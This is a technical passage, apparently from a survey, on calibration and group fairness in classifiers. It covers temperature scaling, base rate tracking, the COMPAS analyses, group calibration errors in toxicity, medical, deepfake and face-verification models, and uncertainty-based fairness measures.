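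### Reversing a gap without changing a prediction

With two classes, confidence depends only on the margin m, which is the larger logit minus the smaller one. At temperature T, it is

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/T}}$$

Take two invented groups. In group A, half the cases have a margin of 6 and half have a margin of 0.2, so the model finds them either very easy or nearly tied. In group B, every case has a margin of 2. Their mean confidence at three temperatures is:

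| Temperature | Group A, margin 6 | Group A, margin 0.2 | Group A, mean | Group B, mean | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.550 | 0.774 | 0.881 | −0.107 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.525 | 0.739 | 0.731 | +0.008 |
| 4 | 0.818 | 0.512 | 0.665 | 0.622 | +0.043 |

The model is about 11 points more confident about group B at a temperature of 1, but about 4 points more confident about group A at a temperature of 4. The gap changes sign just below a temperature of 1.9, although changing the temperature doesn't change the label of any case.

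The reversal happens because confidence can't rise above 1. At a temperature of 1, a margin of 2 already gives a confidence of 0.88. Raising the margin to 6 adds only 12 points, while lowering it to 0.2 subtracts 33, so group A's near-ties make its mean confidence lower than group B's. At a temperature of 4, the same changes add 20 points and subtract 11. Mean confidence then depends mostly on the average margin, which is 3.1 in group A and 2 in group B.

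Some gaps cannot reverse in this way. If we rank the cases in each group by margin, and group A has the larger margin at every rank, then group A has the higher mean confidence at every temperature. A reversal can happen only if the margins are spread differently in the two groups, for example when one group has both more easy cases and more near-ties.

Suppose the model classifies 75% of each group correctly. The accuracy gap is zero, so at every temperature the whole confidence gap comes from miscalibration. At a temperature of 1, the model is overconfident by 2 points for group A and 13 for group B. At a temperature of 4, it is underconfident by 8 points for group A and 13 for group B.

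Comparing the raw confidence gaps of uncalibrated models is therefore risky. One model might look more confident about men and another about women only because the second has larger logits. Two versions of the same network, saved at different points in training, could differ in the same way, since networks often scale up their logits late in training. With language models, users can usually change the temperature, so two auditors could report opposite gaps for the same model and the same multiple-choice questions. A comparison is more informative if researchers first calibrate each model by the same rule, or if they report each group's accuracy and net overconfidence along with the temperature.

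The raw gap still matters when people act on raw probabilities. A clinic that sees an average confidence of 0.77 for one group and 0.88 for another may order more second opinions for the first group, even though the gap reverses at a temperature the clinic doesn't use.

### A separate temperature for each group

The obvious remedy is to fit one temperature for men and another for women. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes the standard fitting procedure as an algorithm that takes a dataset and a model and returns a temperature. A developer can run it separately on each group's data.

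If the hospital classifier gives every man a confidence of 0.90 and every woman 0.80, a temperature of 1.27 for men and 0.80 for women brings both to 0.85, which is the classifier's accuracy for both groups. Choosing each temperature so that mean confidence matches accuracy makes the confidence gap equal the accuracy gap, so the confidence gap then adds no information.

Confidence and accuracy match only on average. Suppose the model classifies 75% of group A's cases correctly at both margins. A temperature of about 1.71 brings the group's mean confidence to 0.75, but confidence is 0.97 on the easy-looking cases and 0.53 on the near-ties. The net overconfidence is zero, but the ECE is 0.22. Using one temperature per group can raise or lower the group's confidence, but it can't fix logits that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

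Separate temperatures also give different probabilities to people with identical logits. With the hospital's two temperatures, a man and a woman who both have a margin of 2 would get confidences of 0.83 and 0.92. The hospital could defend the difference by noting that predictions with the same margin have been right at different rates for men and women. But the system would need to know each patient's sex, and a patient might reasonably ask why sex matters when the logits are the same.

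Fitting a temperature can also fail when a group is small. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model makes no mistakes on the validation data, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the fitted model becomes completely certain of every answer. For a model with 85% accuracy, a validation set of ten people contains no mistakes about one time in five. Minority groups are the most likely to have so few examples. As one safeguard, Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that scaling can never raise confidence. This would block the correction for the women in the hospital example, who need a temperature of 0.80.

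Developers can learn from group temperatures without using them to adjust the model's outputs. Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used it to test whether the probabilities from a two-class model were calibrated. A fitted temperature clearly different from 1 shows that they are not. Fitting one for each group would show whether the hospital's model is overconfident or underconfident for men and for women.

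### Base rate tracking

The same subtraction works for positive-class scores. Let M be a group's mean score and μ its base rate:

$$M_a - M_b = (\mu_a - \mu_b) + \bigl[(M_a - \mu_a) - (M_b - \mu_b)\bigr]$$

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed in 2022 that a fair algorithm must make the last term zero, a criterion he called base rate tracking. It requires the gap in mean scores to equal the gap in base rates, so any average overestimate or underestimate must be the same for every group.

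Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, splits the criterion into two requirements. The first is that mean scores must not differ by more than the base rates do, because only a relevant difference between the groups can justify treating them differently. The second is that mean scores must not differ by less than the base rates do. Eva illustrates the second requirement with a pretrial tool that predicts similar reoffending rates for women and men when women reoffend much less often, which he considers plainly unfair to the women.

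We can apply both halves to confidence by treating "the model's answer is correct" as the outcome. The base rate is then the model's accuracy, and the score is its confidence. The hospital classifier violates the first half because its confidence differs between the sexes but its accuracy does not. The model with equal confidence and unequal accuracy violates the second. Eva discusses risk scores, not confidence in the predicted class.

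Base rate tracking is weaker than calibration within groups. A calibrated model's mean score equals the base rate in every group, so it always satisfies base rate tracking, but a model can satisfy base rate tracking without being calibrated. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two groups of three people. Two people in one group and one in the other have the predicted property, so the base rates are 2/3 and 1/3. The model gives everyone in the first group a score of 5/6 and everyone in the second 1/2. Both scores are 1/6 above the group's base rate, so the model satisfies base rate tracking but is not calibrated.

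The result in this example also depends on whether we compare differences or ratios. The mean score is 1.25 times the base rate in the first group and 1.5 times in the second, so the model fails a ratio version of the criterion. Eva leaves open which version is better.

Like the distribution measures, base rate tracking can't detect a lender that swaps scores between members of the same group, because it compares only averages. Eva accepts this, since he offers the criterion only as a necessary condition for fairness. He adds that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would detect such swaps if they were common.

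### Why weak calibration is not enough

Eva's main target is a weaker form of calibration, on which defenders of risk scores often rely. Alexandra Chouldechova calls it test fairness in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), and others call it weak calibration or predictive equity. It requires people with the same score to have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to:

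$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\ a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\ b)$$

Weak calibration requires people with the same score s to have the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Unlike full calibration, it doesn't require that chance to equal s. If 20% of the people with a score of 0.8 in each group reoffend, the scores are weakly calibrated, although they are far too high.

Eva argues that weakly calibrated scores can still be unfair. Weak calibration compares people who have the same score, so it doesn't limit how many members of each group get high scores. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and a tool gives a score of 0.8 to 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, and 0.2 to everyone else. If the scores are unrelated to reoffending within each group, half of the people with either score reoffend in both groups, so the scores are weakly calibrated. But the groups' mean scores are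 0.74 and 0.26, a gap of 48 points, which base rate tracking rules out because the groups reoffend equally often.

Full calibration would also rule it out, since a score of 0.8 should mean an 80% chance. Every model that fails base rate tracking also fails full calibration. The argument therefore works against people who think weak calibration is enough, but it gives those who already require full calibration no new reason to object to a model.

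A developer can also repair any weakly calibrated tool by replacing each score with the actual chance of the outcome at that score, which is the same for all groups. In the example, both 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.5. The new scores are fully calibrated in every group and satisfy base rate tracking. The conversion is the same for everyone, so it does not require knowing anyone's group. As with temperature, the original gap came from the numbers the tool attached to its predictions. Before the repair, that gap could still do harm, because a judge who reads 0.8 beside one name and 0.2 beside another is unlikely to treat the two people alike.

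### Testing COMPAS

COMPAS is a good test of the disagreement because Chouldechova found that it comes close to weak calibration for Black and white defendants. In *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Crespo, Rando and colleagues (including Eva) used four measures of how far its average risk scores deviate from actual reoffending rates across ethnic groups, and found significant deviations on all four. They concluded that supporters of base rate tracking have good reason to worry about racial bias in COMPAS.

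COMPAS scores are deciles from 1 to 10, so a score of 7 does not mean a 70% chance of reoffending. To compare mean scores with base rates, an analyst must first put both on a common scale, and the size of the deviation depends on how the analyst does this. Replacing each decile with the reoffending rate observed at that decile would remove most of the deviation, to the extent that COMPAS is weakly calibrated. The finding of Crespo and colleagues is therefore better evidence that people who read COMPAS scores as probabilities will be misled than that COMPAS ranks Black defendants wrongly relative to white defendants.

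An earlier comparison avoids the problem of scale by counting people. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness**"*, set the share of each group that COMPAS classed as high risk against the share that reoffended, using data published by ProPublica:

| Group | Defendants | Reoffended | Classed as high risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,695 | 51.4% | 58.8% | +7.4 points |
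| White | 2,454 | 39.3% | 34.8% | −4.5 points |

The gap in high-risk labels is 24 points, twice the gap in reoffending. Miconi proves that some mismatch between these gaps is unavoidable if a high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups, their base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes. A mismatch alone may therefore not show that the tool fails base rate tracking when that test is applied to labels instead of scores.

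The effect can be large. Suppose that in both groups 60% of the people labelled high risk reoffend, as do 30% of the rest. If 51% of one group and 39% of the other reoffend, the tool must have labelled 70% of the first group and 30% of the second as high risk. A 12-point gap in reoffending then produces a 40-point gap in labels, even though each label corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the fuller version of Chouldechova's paper, found that COMPAS labels were about equally reliable for the two groups at high-risk cutoffs of 4 or above. So Miconi's figures are roughly what we should expect from an imperfect tool whose labels are equally reliable for both groups, and they add little to the case against COMPAS. There is no such conflict for calibrated scores, which is a reason to apply base rate tracking to scores and not to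 labels.

The base rates are also in doubt. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error in ProPublica's dataset that inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error hardly affects accuracy or the false-positive and false-negative rates, but it matters far more for base rate tracking, which compares scores directly with the reoffending rate. The difference version of the criterion would give the same result if the correction lowered both groups' rates by the same number of points. If it lowered them in proportion, the gap in base rates would shrink, and COMPAS would deviate further from the criterion.

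### Stewart's reply

Base rate tracking is weaker than calibration, but Stewart and colleagues prove that it also conflicts with the balance conditions unless the base rates are equal or the model is perfect. The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues used calibration only to make each group's mean score equal its base rate, and a weaker condition is enough. When balance holds, the gap in mean scores is (μ₁ − μ₂)(y − x), where y and x are again the average scores of true positives and true negatives. Base rate tracking requires that gap to equal μ₁ − μ₂, so if the base rates differ, y − x must equal 1, as before. The ratio version of base rate tracking leads to the same result.

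Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, look for a part of calibration that is compatible with balance. Their candidate, Spanning, requires only that a group's base rate lie between its lowest and highest scores. In one of their examples, actual positives score 2/3 and actual negatives 1/3 in both groups, and the base rates are 1/3 and 2/3. These scores satisfy both balance and Spanning, but the group means are 4/9 and 5/9. The model therefore overestimates the low-risk group, underestimates the high-risk group and shrinks a 33-point gap in base rates to 11 points, which the second half of Eva's criterion forbids.

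Rush Stewart's own reply, in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), is to ask what a model would look like if it satisfied a given criterion for every way of dividing the population. He calls the answer the criterion's ideal. He considers every division because fairness between men and women doesn't guarantee fairness between older and younger women, or between rural and urban residents.

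The ideal for base rate tracking is perfect prediction. If each person is treated as a group of one, their base rate is 1 or 0, and the criterion requires score minus outcome to be the same for everyone. This difference can't be positive, because a person with outcome 1 can't score above 1, or negative, because a person with outcome 0 can't score below 0. It must therefore be zero, which means every score equals the outcome.

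The ratio version has a weaker ideal, which requires a score of 0 for everyone with outcome 0 and the same score for everyone with outcome 1. That shared score could be very low. For example, if the outcome is repaying a loan, all the reliable borrowers could score 0.05 and fall below the lender's threshold. Eva had left the choice between the two versions open, but Stewart counts this as a reason to prefer the difference version. Weak calibration does worst because its ideal only forbids giving the same score to two people with different outcomes. It therefore allows very high scores for every member of one racial group and very low scores for everyone else. On this point, Stewart's analysis supports Eva's view that weak calibration is not enough.

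One objection is that fairness is needed only for groups such as races and sexes, not for every conceivable group. Stewart answers that a bias against rural people would matter ethically even if no official list of protected groups mentioned them. He doesn't claim that the ideals settle which criteria fairness requires, and he rejects using them to test whether a single criterion is necessary. Calibration implies many weak conditions with unattractive ideals, including the ratio version of base rate tracking, so anyone who thinks calibration is necessary must accept those conditions too.

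Stewart and his co-authors also leave open whether a model treats people unfairly when it is equally overconfident about every group. On one view, this is a failure of accuracy and not of fairness, because no group fares worse than another. On the other, a defendant whose risk the tool overstates has a complaint even if it overstates everyone else's risk too. Base rate tracking fits the first view, since an error common to all groups cancels out when they are compared. Such an error also cancels out in a confidence gap, so a model that overstates its accuracy by 20 points for both men and women may have no gap.

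## What calibration tests of neural classifiers find group by group

A calibration test on a whole population mostly measures the largest group, so a network can pass the test and still be badly calibrated for small groups. Surana (2026) reports this result in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* for DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to recognize toxic comments. Surana sampled 200,000 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of 1.8 million online comments, about 8% of which are toxic. The network was trained on 160,000 of the sampled comments and tested on 20,000.

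Of the test comments, 18,217 mention none of the identities in the study. The network classified about 95% of all test comments correctly, and its overall ECE was 0.013, which is close to perfect. But the ECE was higher for every identity than for comments that mention none, by between 0.029 and 0.134. The table gives these figures for the plain network and for two versions that Surana trained to be fairer:

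| Identity mentioned | Comments | ECE, plain network | ECE, reweighting | ECE, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,217 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Female | 566 | 0.039 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| Male | 506 | 0.043 | 0.110 | 0.128 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.042 | 0.074 | 0.110 |
| White | 276 | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.071 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| Black | 146 | 0.095 | 0.255 | 0.145 |
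| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.096 | 0.178 | 0.114 |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.144 | 0.185 | 0.129 |

Comments are grouped by the identity they mention, not by who wrote them, so the "Black" row contains comments that mention Black people. Surana concludes that the network is overconfident about comments that mention an identity. The ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the evidence for this conclusion comes from reliability diagrams, which are noisy for groups this small.

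### What fairer training and temperature scaling changed

Reweighting weights each training comment in inverse proportion to the size of its group, up to a maximum of 50. A group is a combination of identity and label, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. Surana hoped this would stop the network from treating identity words as signs of toxicity, and by one measure it did. In the plain network, a toxic comment that mentioned no identity scored higher than a harmless comment mentioning white people 78% of the time. Reweighting raised this to 88%, and the corresponding figure improved for all eight identities.

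Calibration got worse for all eight identities. The expected calibration error (ECE) roughly tripled for comments that mention white or Black people. A plausible cause is that the weights make toxic and harmless comments count about equally within each identity, so the network no longer learns from their true frequencies.

The average score hides some of the damage. Among harmless comments mentioning white people, the mean toxicity score fell from 0.214 to 0.129, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%, and 3.8%, about seven comments, scored above 0.99. A calibrated network is wrong less than once per hundred predictions at that level, so seven such errors should take at least 700 comments, and the whole group has only 276. Martin-Maroto and colleagues base a metric on this reasoning, the Calibrated Size Ratio, which adds up 1/(1 − confidence) over all errors and divides the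 total by the number of cases. The ratio averages 1 for a calibrated model and would be at least 2.5 for this group.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) reweights groups during training so that the group with the highest loss counts for more. After this training, none of the eight calibration gaps differed significantly from zero, mainly because the ECE for comments without an identity rose from 0.010 to 0.118. Seven of the eight identity groups also had a higher ECE than under the plain network. This may not be a fair test of the method, because comments without an identity still held 83% of the group weight.

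Surana then tried temperature scaling, but the best temperature for all three networks was 1.0, which changes nothing. One temperature can't correct groups that err by different amounts, and the validation data were mostly comments without an identity. But three differently trained networks are unlikely to all need exactly 1.0, unless the search covered only a few widely spaced values, so the result is weak evidence that no single temperature could have helped the two retrained networks.

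### Small groups look worse calibrated by chance

Some of the plain network's gaps may not be real, because the ECE tends to be too high in small samples. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated for both men and women, reporting a confidence of 0.8 for everyone and being right 80% of the time in the long run for each group. A hospital tests it on 2,500 men and 25 women. We would expect 20 correct answers for the women, but 18 or 22 would be unsurprising, and either result gives an ECE of 0.08. Chance errors in either direction count as miscalibration, so they don't average out over repeated tests. The average ECE would be about 0.006 for the men and 0.063 for the women.

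Using more bins makes this worse, because each bin holds fewer cases. With 15 bins, as in the toxicity study, and evenly spread scores, a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of about 1.2 divided by the square root of the number of cases. That is 0.009 for 18,217 comments, 0.07 for 276 and 0.13 for 83. The plain network's figures were 0.010, 0.087 and 0.144. Real toxicity scores bunch near zero, where chance errors are smaller, so chance probably explains less than this comparison suggests, but it could still explain much of the difference between the rows. The figures of 0.257 and 0.255 after reweighting are far too large to be due to chance.

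Surana's confidence intervals don't settle the matter, even though all eight exclude zero for the plain network. They come from a bootstrap, which recomputes the gap on many random resamples of the test set. Resampling adds more noise, which tends to make the ECE higher in the resamples than in the original data. For comments that mention Black people, the measured gap was 0.085, close to the bottom of its interval of 0.077 to 0.180. A pivotal interval partly corrects for this by reflecting the interval around the measured value. It would include zero both for these comments (−0.010 to 0.093) and for those that mention women (−0.002 to 0.032). For comments that mention white people, the pivotal interval after reweighting would still exclude zero (0.176 to 0.282).

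In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023), Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues trained a network to tell malignant from benign skin lesions. They used Brazilian photographs with about 20 light-skinned cases for every dark-skinned one. Over 25 random splits of the data, the network separated the two kinds of lesion about equally well for both groups, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher for dark skin. When the researchers cut the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one, the difference in ECE disappeared.

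A smaller test set also makes a real difference harder to detect, so the disappearance alone is weak evidence. The researchers therefore compared the full light-skinned test set with a reduced version of it. The same network looked significantly worse calibrated on the reduced version, although the patients came from the same group. The researchers found the same effect in artificial data built to be perfectly calibrated. The effect was weaker in data built to be badly miscalibrated, because real errors outweighed chance ones. An audit is therefore most likely to be misleading just after a developer has recalibrated a model.

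The simplest safeguard is to test every group on the same number of cases. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) recommends this, along with unbiased estimators. When the smallest group has very few cases, Ricci Lara and colleagues prefer to recalibrate the model and measure how much its loss falls. In their artificial data, this measure barely changed with sample size.

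Net overconfidence avoids the upward bias because it keeps its sign, so chance errors above and below zero cancel over repeated tests. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* reports net overconfidence for twelve groups, using a tree-based model rather than a neural network. Mean confidence was between 56% and 58% in every group, while accuracy ranged from 44% to 55%. Net overconfidence ranged from 1.7 points for Asian and other respondents with some college education to 11.6 points for Hispanic college graduates. Real errors can also cancel in this measure, so an auditor needs the ECE as well.

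### Gaps that vanished on a second look

A calibration gap can also come from a bug in the measurement. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) withdraws calibration gaps by gender, age and skin appearance that an earlier version had reported for a deepfake detector. The earlier code sorted images by score and split the list into bins of equal size. When many images had the same score, they stayed in file order, and the file listed real and fake images in separate blocks. Many bins therefore contained only real images or only fakes.

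In one case the recalibrated detector gave nearly every image a score of 0.838, and 83.0% of the images were fake, so the ECE should have been 0.008, but the code calculated 0.268. The bug distorted the ECE most where the detector was weakest, because recalibrating a weak detector tends to give most images the same score. After Biswas broke the ties at random, every group's ECE fell to between a quarter and a half of its earlier value, the gender gap changed sign, and no gap differed significantly from zero.

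The detector may still be better calibrated for some groups than for others. The test images came from only 70 people, and many images of one person carry less information than as many images of different people. Biswas accounted for this by resampling people rather than individual images. The gap between the worst age group and the whole test set was 0.045, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.062, so the true difference could be substantial.

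The calibration gap between groups also depended on the sample in data from intensive-care patients. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a model's calibration was far worse for African American patients in a public subsample of the eICU database. In the full database, the model was quite well calibrated, and its calibration was still worse for African American patients but by much less.

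Large samples create the opposite difficulty, since a strict test will reject almost any model. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, examined the winner of a 2020 melanoma-detection contest on 10,982 skin images. The model ranked melanomas above benign lesions about equally well for women and men, both under and over 50. But a test that searches for any miscalibrated subgroup, without a preset list of groups, decisively rejected calibration. In that test, age was the patient characteristic most closely tied to the errors. The model overestimated risk much more than it underestimated it.

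However, the researchers had set the test's tolerance to zero, so it could detect departures from perfect calibration but not whether the errors were large enough to matter to a patient. The similar rankings are also less reassuring than they seem, because only 67 of the 5,306 images from patients under 50 showed melanomas. The researchers could say little about dark skin because only 22 of the 603 images in their second dataset came from people with the fourth of six standard skin types, and none came from people with the two darkest.

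All of these intervals and tests treat the trained model as fixed, but a developer who retrains it on slightly different data may get a different gap. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, 2026) proposes a nested bootstrap to measure this variation. The outer loop resamples the whole dataset and splits it into training and validation parts. The inner loop resamples the training part, fits a new model each time and measures its unfairness on the validation part. A regulator can use the resulting range of unfairness values to estimate how often the training procedure produces a model that breaks a given limit. Fitting a new model at every inner step takes a lot of computation for a large network. The paper also warns that a correction applied to a finished model can't capture this uncertainty, because it treats the model as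 a black box.

### When the same similarity means different things

Face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person, has far larger test sets, so its group gaps are less likely to be noise. A network turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. The system declares a match if the similarity between the two embeddings exceeds a threshold.

The same similarity score from a face recognition system can mean a different chance of a true match for different ethnic groups. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) tests one curve that converts similarity into probability for everybody. On a standard set of test pairs, the curve overestimated the chance of a match for Asian pairs and underestimated it for white pairs. At any single threshold, the system therefore falsely matches Asian people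 more often than white people. Making the curve more accurate for the population as a whole would not help, because a single rising curve keeps all pairs in the same order.

In *FairCal*, Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2021) proposed fitting several calibration curves without needing to know anyone's ethnicity. Their method sorts the embeddings of a calibration set into 100 clusters of similar faces and fits a separate curve in each cluster. If both photographs in a new pair fall into the same cluster, the system uses that cluster's curve. Otherwise it averages the results from the two clusters' curves, giving more weight to the cluster with more calibration pairs. They also tested a version, Oracle, that fits one curve per recorded demographic group.

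The table gives the calibration error averaged over the groups. This error is the largest distance between the cumulative predicted and actual matches, not the ECE. RFW contains about 24,000 pairs of faces, and BFW contains about 890,000.

| Network and test pairs | One curve for all | FairCal | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (VGGFace2), RFW | 6.37% | 1.37% | 1.18% |
| FaceNet (Webface), RFW | 5.55% | 1.75% | 1.35% |
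| FaceNet (Webface), BFW | 6.77% | 3.09% | 2.23% |
| ArcFace, BFW | 2.57% | 2.49% | 1.41% |

FairCal came close to Oracle on RFW but barely helped ArcFace, the most accurate of the networks. FairCal also narrowed the gap between groups in false matches. In one test, with a threshold that falsely matched 5% of all pairs of different people, the original system was 15 times as likely to make a false match for Black people as for white people. FairCal reduced that ratio to 1.2.

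Brown and Russell replaced the clusters with a continuous correction. Their simplest version is a logistic regression that predicts the probability of a match from the two embeddings' similarity and midpoint. The midpoint indicates which region of the embedding space the faces come from, so the regression can learn that a similarity of 0.6 is stronger evidence of a match in one region than in another. Like FairCal, it does not need ethnicity labels.

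One of their two main measures of fairness was the highest (worst) Brier score of any group. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a match, 0 otherwise). Averaged over nine combinations of network and dataset, the worst group's score was 0.067 for their method, 0.073 for FairCal, and 0.076 for Oracle, which is given each person's group.

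Brown and Russell's method improves on FairCal's Brier score, but this may not reflect better calibration, because the Brier score also rewards separating true matches from false ones. On RFW with one ArcFace network, the method's overall ECE was 0.022, compared with 0.017 for FairCal. It ranked pairs better than FairCal, but its probabilities matched the actual frequencies slightly less well.

### What recalibration by group needs

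In *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models*, Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues (2023) fit one temperature per group, so their system needs each person's group label, which may be impractical or illegal to use. The face verification methods use the embedding as a proxy for the group. This works only if the embedding carries enough information about the relevant groups. The system is still not blind to ethnicity, because the embedding contains information about it.

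Each group also needs labelled cases, though perhaps not many for a simple correction. Biswas found that about 100 labelled images brought the detector's typical ECE down to between 0.03 and 0.05 for each type of deepfake, even for types on which the detector did worse than chance. More flexible corrections need more labelled cases. When Brown and Russell kept only 5% of the African pairs in their calibration data, the Brier score for African faces rose from 0.066 to 0.077 with their logistic regression, but stayed at 0.075 with a single curve for everyone. The logistic regression, the more flexible method, was therefore better than the single curve for African faces only when the calibration data included plenty of African pairs.

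The labelled cases must also resemble the ones the system will meet. Biswas fitted one correction on six familiar types of deepfake and applied it to new images of all 21 types. The ECE averaged 0.033 for the familiar types that the detector recognized best and 0.451 for the unfamiliar types that it could hardly recognize. A change in the base rate alone can make a calibrated system miscalibrated. Suppose a system is calibrated on RFW pairs, half of which are true matches, and a police force uses it where only one pair in 1,000 is a true match. If nothing else has changed, a pair given a probability of 0.9 has about a 0.9% chance of being a match.

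### What recalibration leaves unchanged

Recalibration by group doesn't help a model tell cases apart within a group. Biswas separated the detector's calibration from its ability to distinguish real images from fakes. After recalibration with suitable labels, calibration was good for nearly every type of deepfake, but the scores were still uninformative for the types that the detector could not recognize. In the face verification tests on RFW, Oracle likewise left the ranking of pairs in the worst-ranked group unchanged. Brown and Russell's method improved that ranking because it used information from the embeddings that the similarity alone does not contain.

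A correction that shifts a group's scores up or down, as well as rescaling them, can move some cases across the 0.5 threshold and change the group's accuracy, which temperature scaling can't do. The order of the cases within the group stays the same.

Brahmbhatt and colleagues prove that a model calibrated within each group is fair in one sense, because it predicts each class as often as that class occurs in the group. The proof assumes that the model draws its answer at random according to its probabilities. Most classifiers pick the most probable class instead, so the guarantee fails for them. In an example from the paper, 20% of the women and 70% of the men are doctors, and the rest are nurses. A model that gives every woman a 0.2 chance of being a doctor and every man a 0.7 chance is calibrated for both sexes, but if it picks the most probable class, it labels every man a doctor and every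 woman a nurse.

In the toxicity study, the plain network's error rate was 20 percentage points higher for comments that mention white people than for comments that mention no identity. Fitting a separate temperature to each group would not change that difference. If it worked, it would make the network 20 points less confident, on average, about comments that mention white people than about comments that mention no identity.

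## Equal uncertainty as a requirement of fairness

Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, would treat such a difference in certainty as a possible bias in itself. They define a model as fair if its uncertainty is the same for every group. The paper first appeared as *Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* and was revised in 2024.

The argument for requiring equal uncertainty has three premises. The first is that a model can be more uncertain about one group even when it is equally accurate for both. The second is that this difference in uncertainty reveals noise or missing data that affects one group more than the other. The third is that worse data for one group is a matter of fairness.

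### How the measure works

An ordinary network gives one set of probabilities per case. Kuzucu and colleagues mostly use a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. Drawing the weights M times (they use M = 10) produces M slightly different networks and therefore M predictions about the same person. Let p_mk be the probability that draw m gives to class k, and let p̄_k be the average over all draws. Adding up the variances over the classes gives

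$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k}\left(p_{mk}-\bar{p}_k\right)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p_{mk}\left(1-p_{mk}\right)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The epistemic part measures how much predictions differ between draws, and the aleatoric part measures how uncertain each draw's prediction is. With two classes, their sum, the predictive uncertainty, is at most 0.5.

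Suppose a lender's network makes two draws for each applicant. For one applicant, both draws give a 0.5 chance of repayment, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.5 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0. For another, one draw gives 0 and the other gives 1, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.5. The average prediction is 0.5 for both, so a single softmax output of 0.5 could not distinguish them.

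Kuzucu and colleagues average each kind of uncertainty over a group and divide one group's average by the other's. A model passes if the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. They take this tolerance from a 2015 paper on disparate impact, which built on a guideline in US employment law. Under that guideline, a group's hiring rate is evidence of discrimination if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. The guideline is about selection rates, so it gives no particular reason to allow a 20% difference in variance.

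They also propose a version for individuals, in which people with similar features should have similar uncertainty.

### What the experiments found

Kuzucu and colleagues first built three synthetic datasets to prove that equal uncertainty is independent of the usual kinds of fairness. Each test set had at most about 40 points per group, so an accuracy of 0.95 means about two errors.

| Synthetic set | Accuracy (two groups) | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Aleatoric ratio | Epistemic ratio |
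|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.4926, 0.1053 | 0.0001, 0.0001 | 4.68 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.1915, 0.2193 | 0.0011, 0.0004 | 0.87 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 0.74, 0.93 | 0.3349, 0.3229 | 0.0002, 0.0002 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Accuracy is equal between the groups in the first two sets, but set 1 fails the test for aleatoric uncertainty and set 2 fails it for epistemic uncertainty. Set 3 passes both tests, although accuracy differs by 19 points between the groups. The failure in set 2 is less serious than a ratio of 2.75 would normally be, because epistemic uncertainty makes up less than 1% of the total in both groups. The set's ratio for predictive uncertainty is 0.88, which passes.

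The researchers then ran tests on three real datasets, including COMPAS and D-Vlog. The COMPAS results come from a network they trained on COMPAS data, not from the COMPAS tool itself. D-Vlog contains features from YouTube videos by people with and without depression.

| Data | Groups | Accuracy | Aleatoric ratio | Epistemic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Black, white | 0.70, 0.68 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
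| COMPAS | Women, men | 0.77, 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| COMPAS | Under 25, over 45 | 0.64, 0.75 | 3.36 | 4.35 |
| Adult | Black, white | 0.86, 0.77 | 1.00 | 151 |
| Adult | Women, men | 0.87, 0.73 | 1.00 | 521 |
| D-Vlog, sound and video | Women, men | 0.59, 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D-Vlog, sound only | Women, men | 0.63, 0.75 | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| D-Vlog, video only | Women, men | 0.63, 0.66 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

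The COMPAS comparison by race comes closest to a real example of equal accuracy and unequal uncertainty, but other measures had already shown a large difference between the groups. The network predicted reoffending 2.84 times as often for Black defendants as for white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it wrongly predicted reoffending for 34% of Black defendants and 10% of white defendants.

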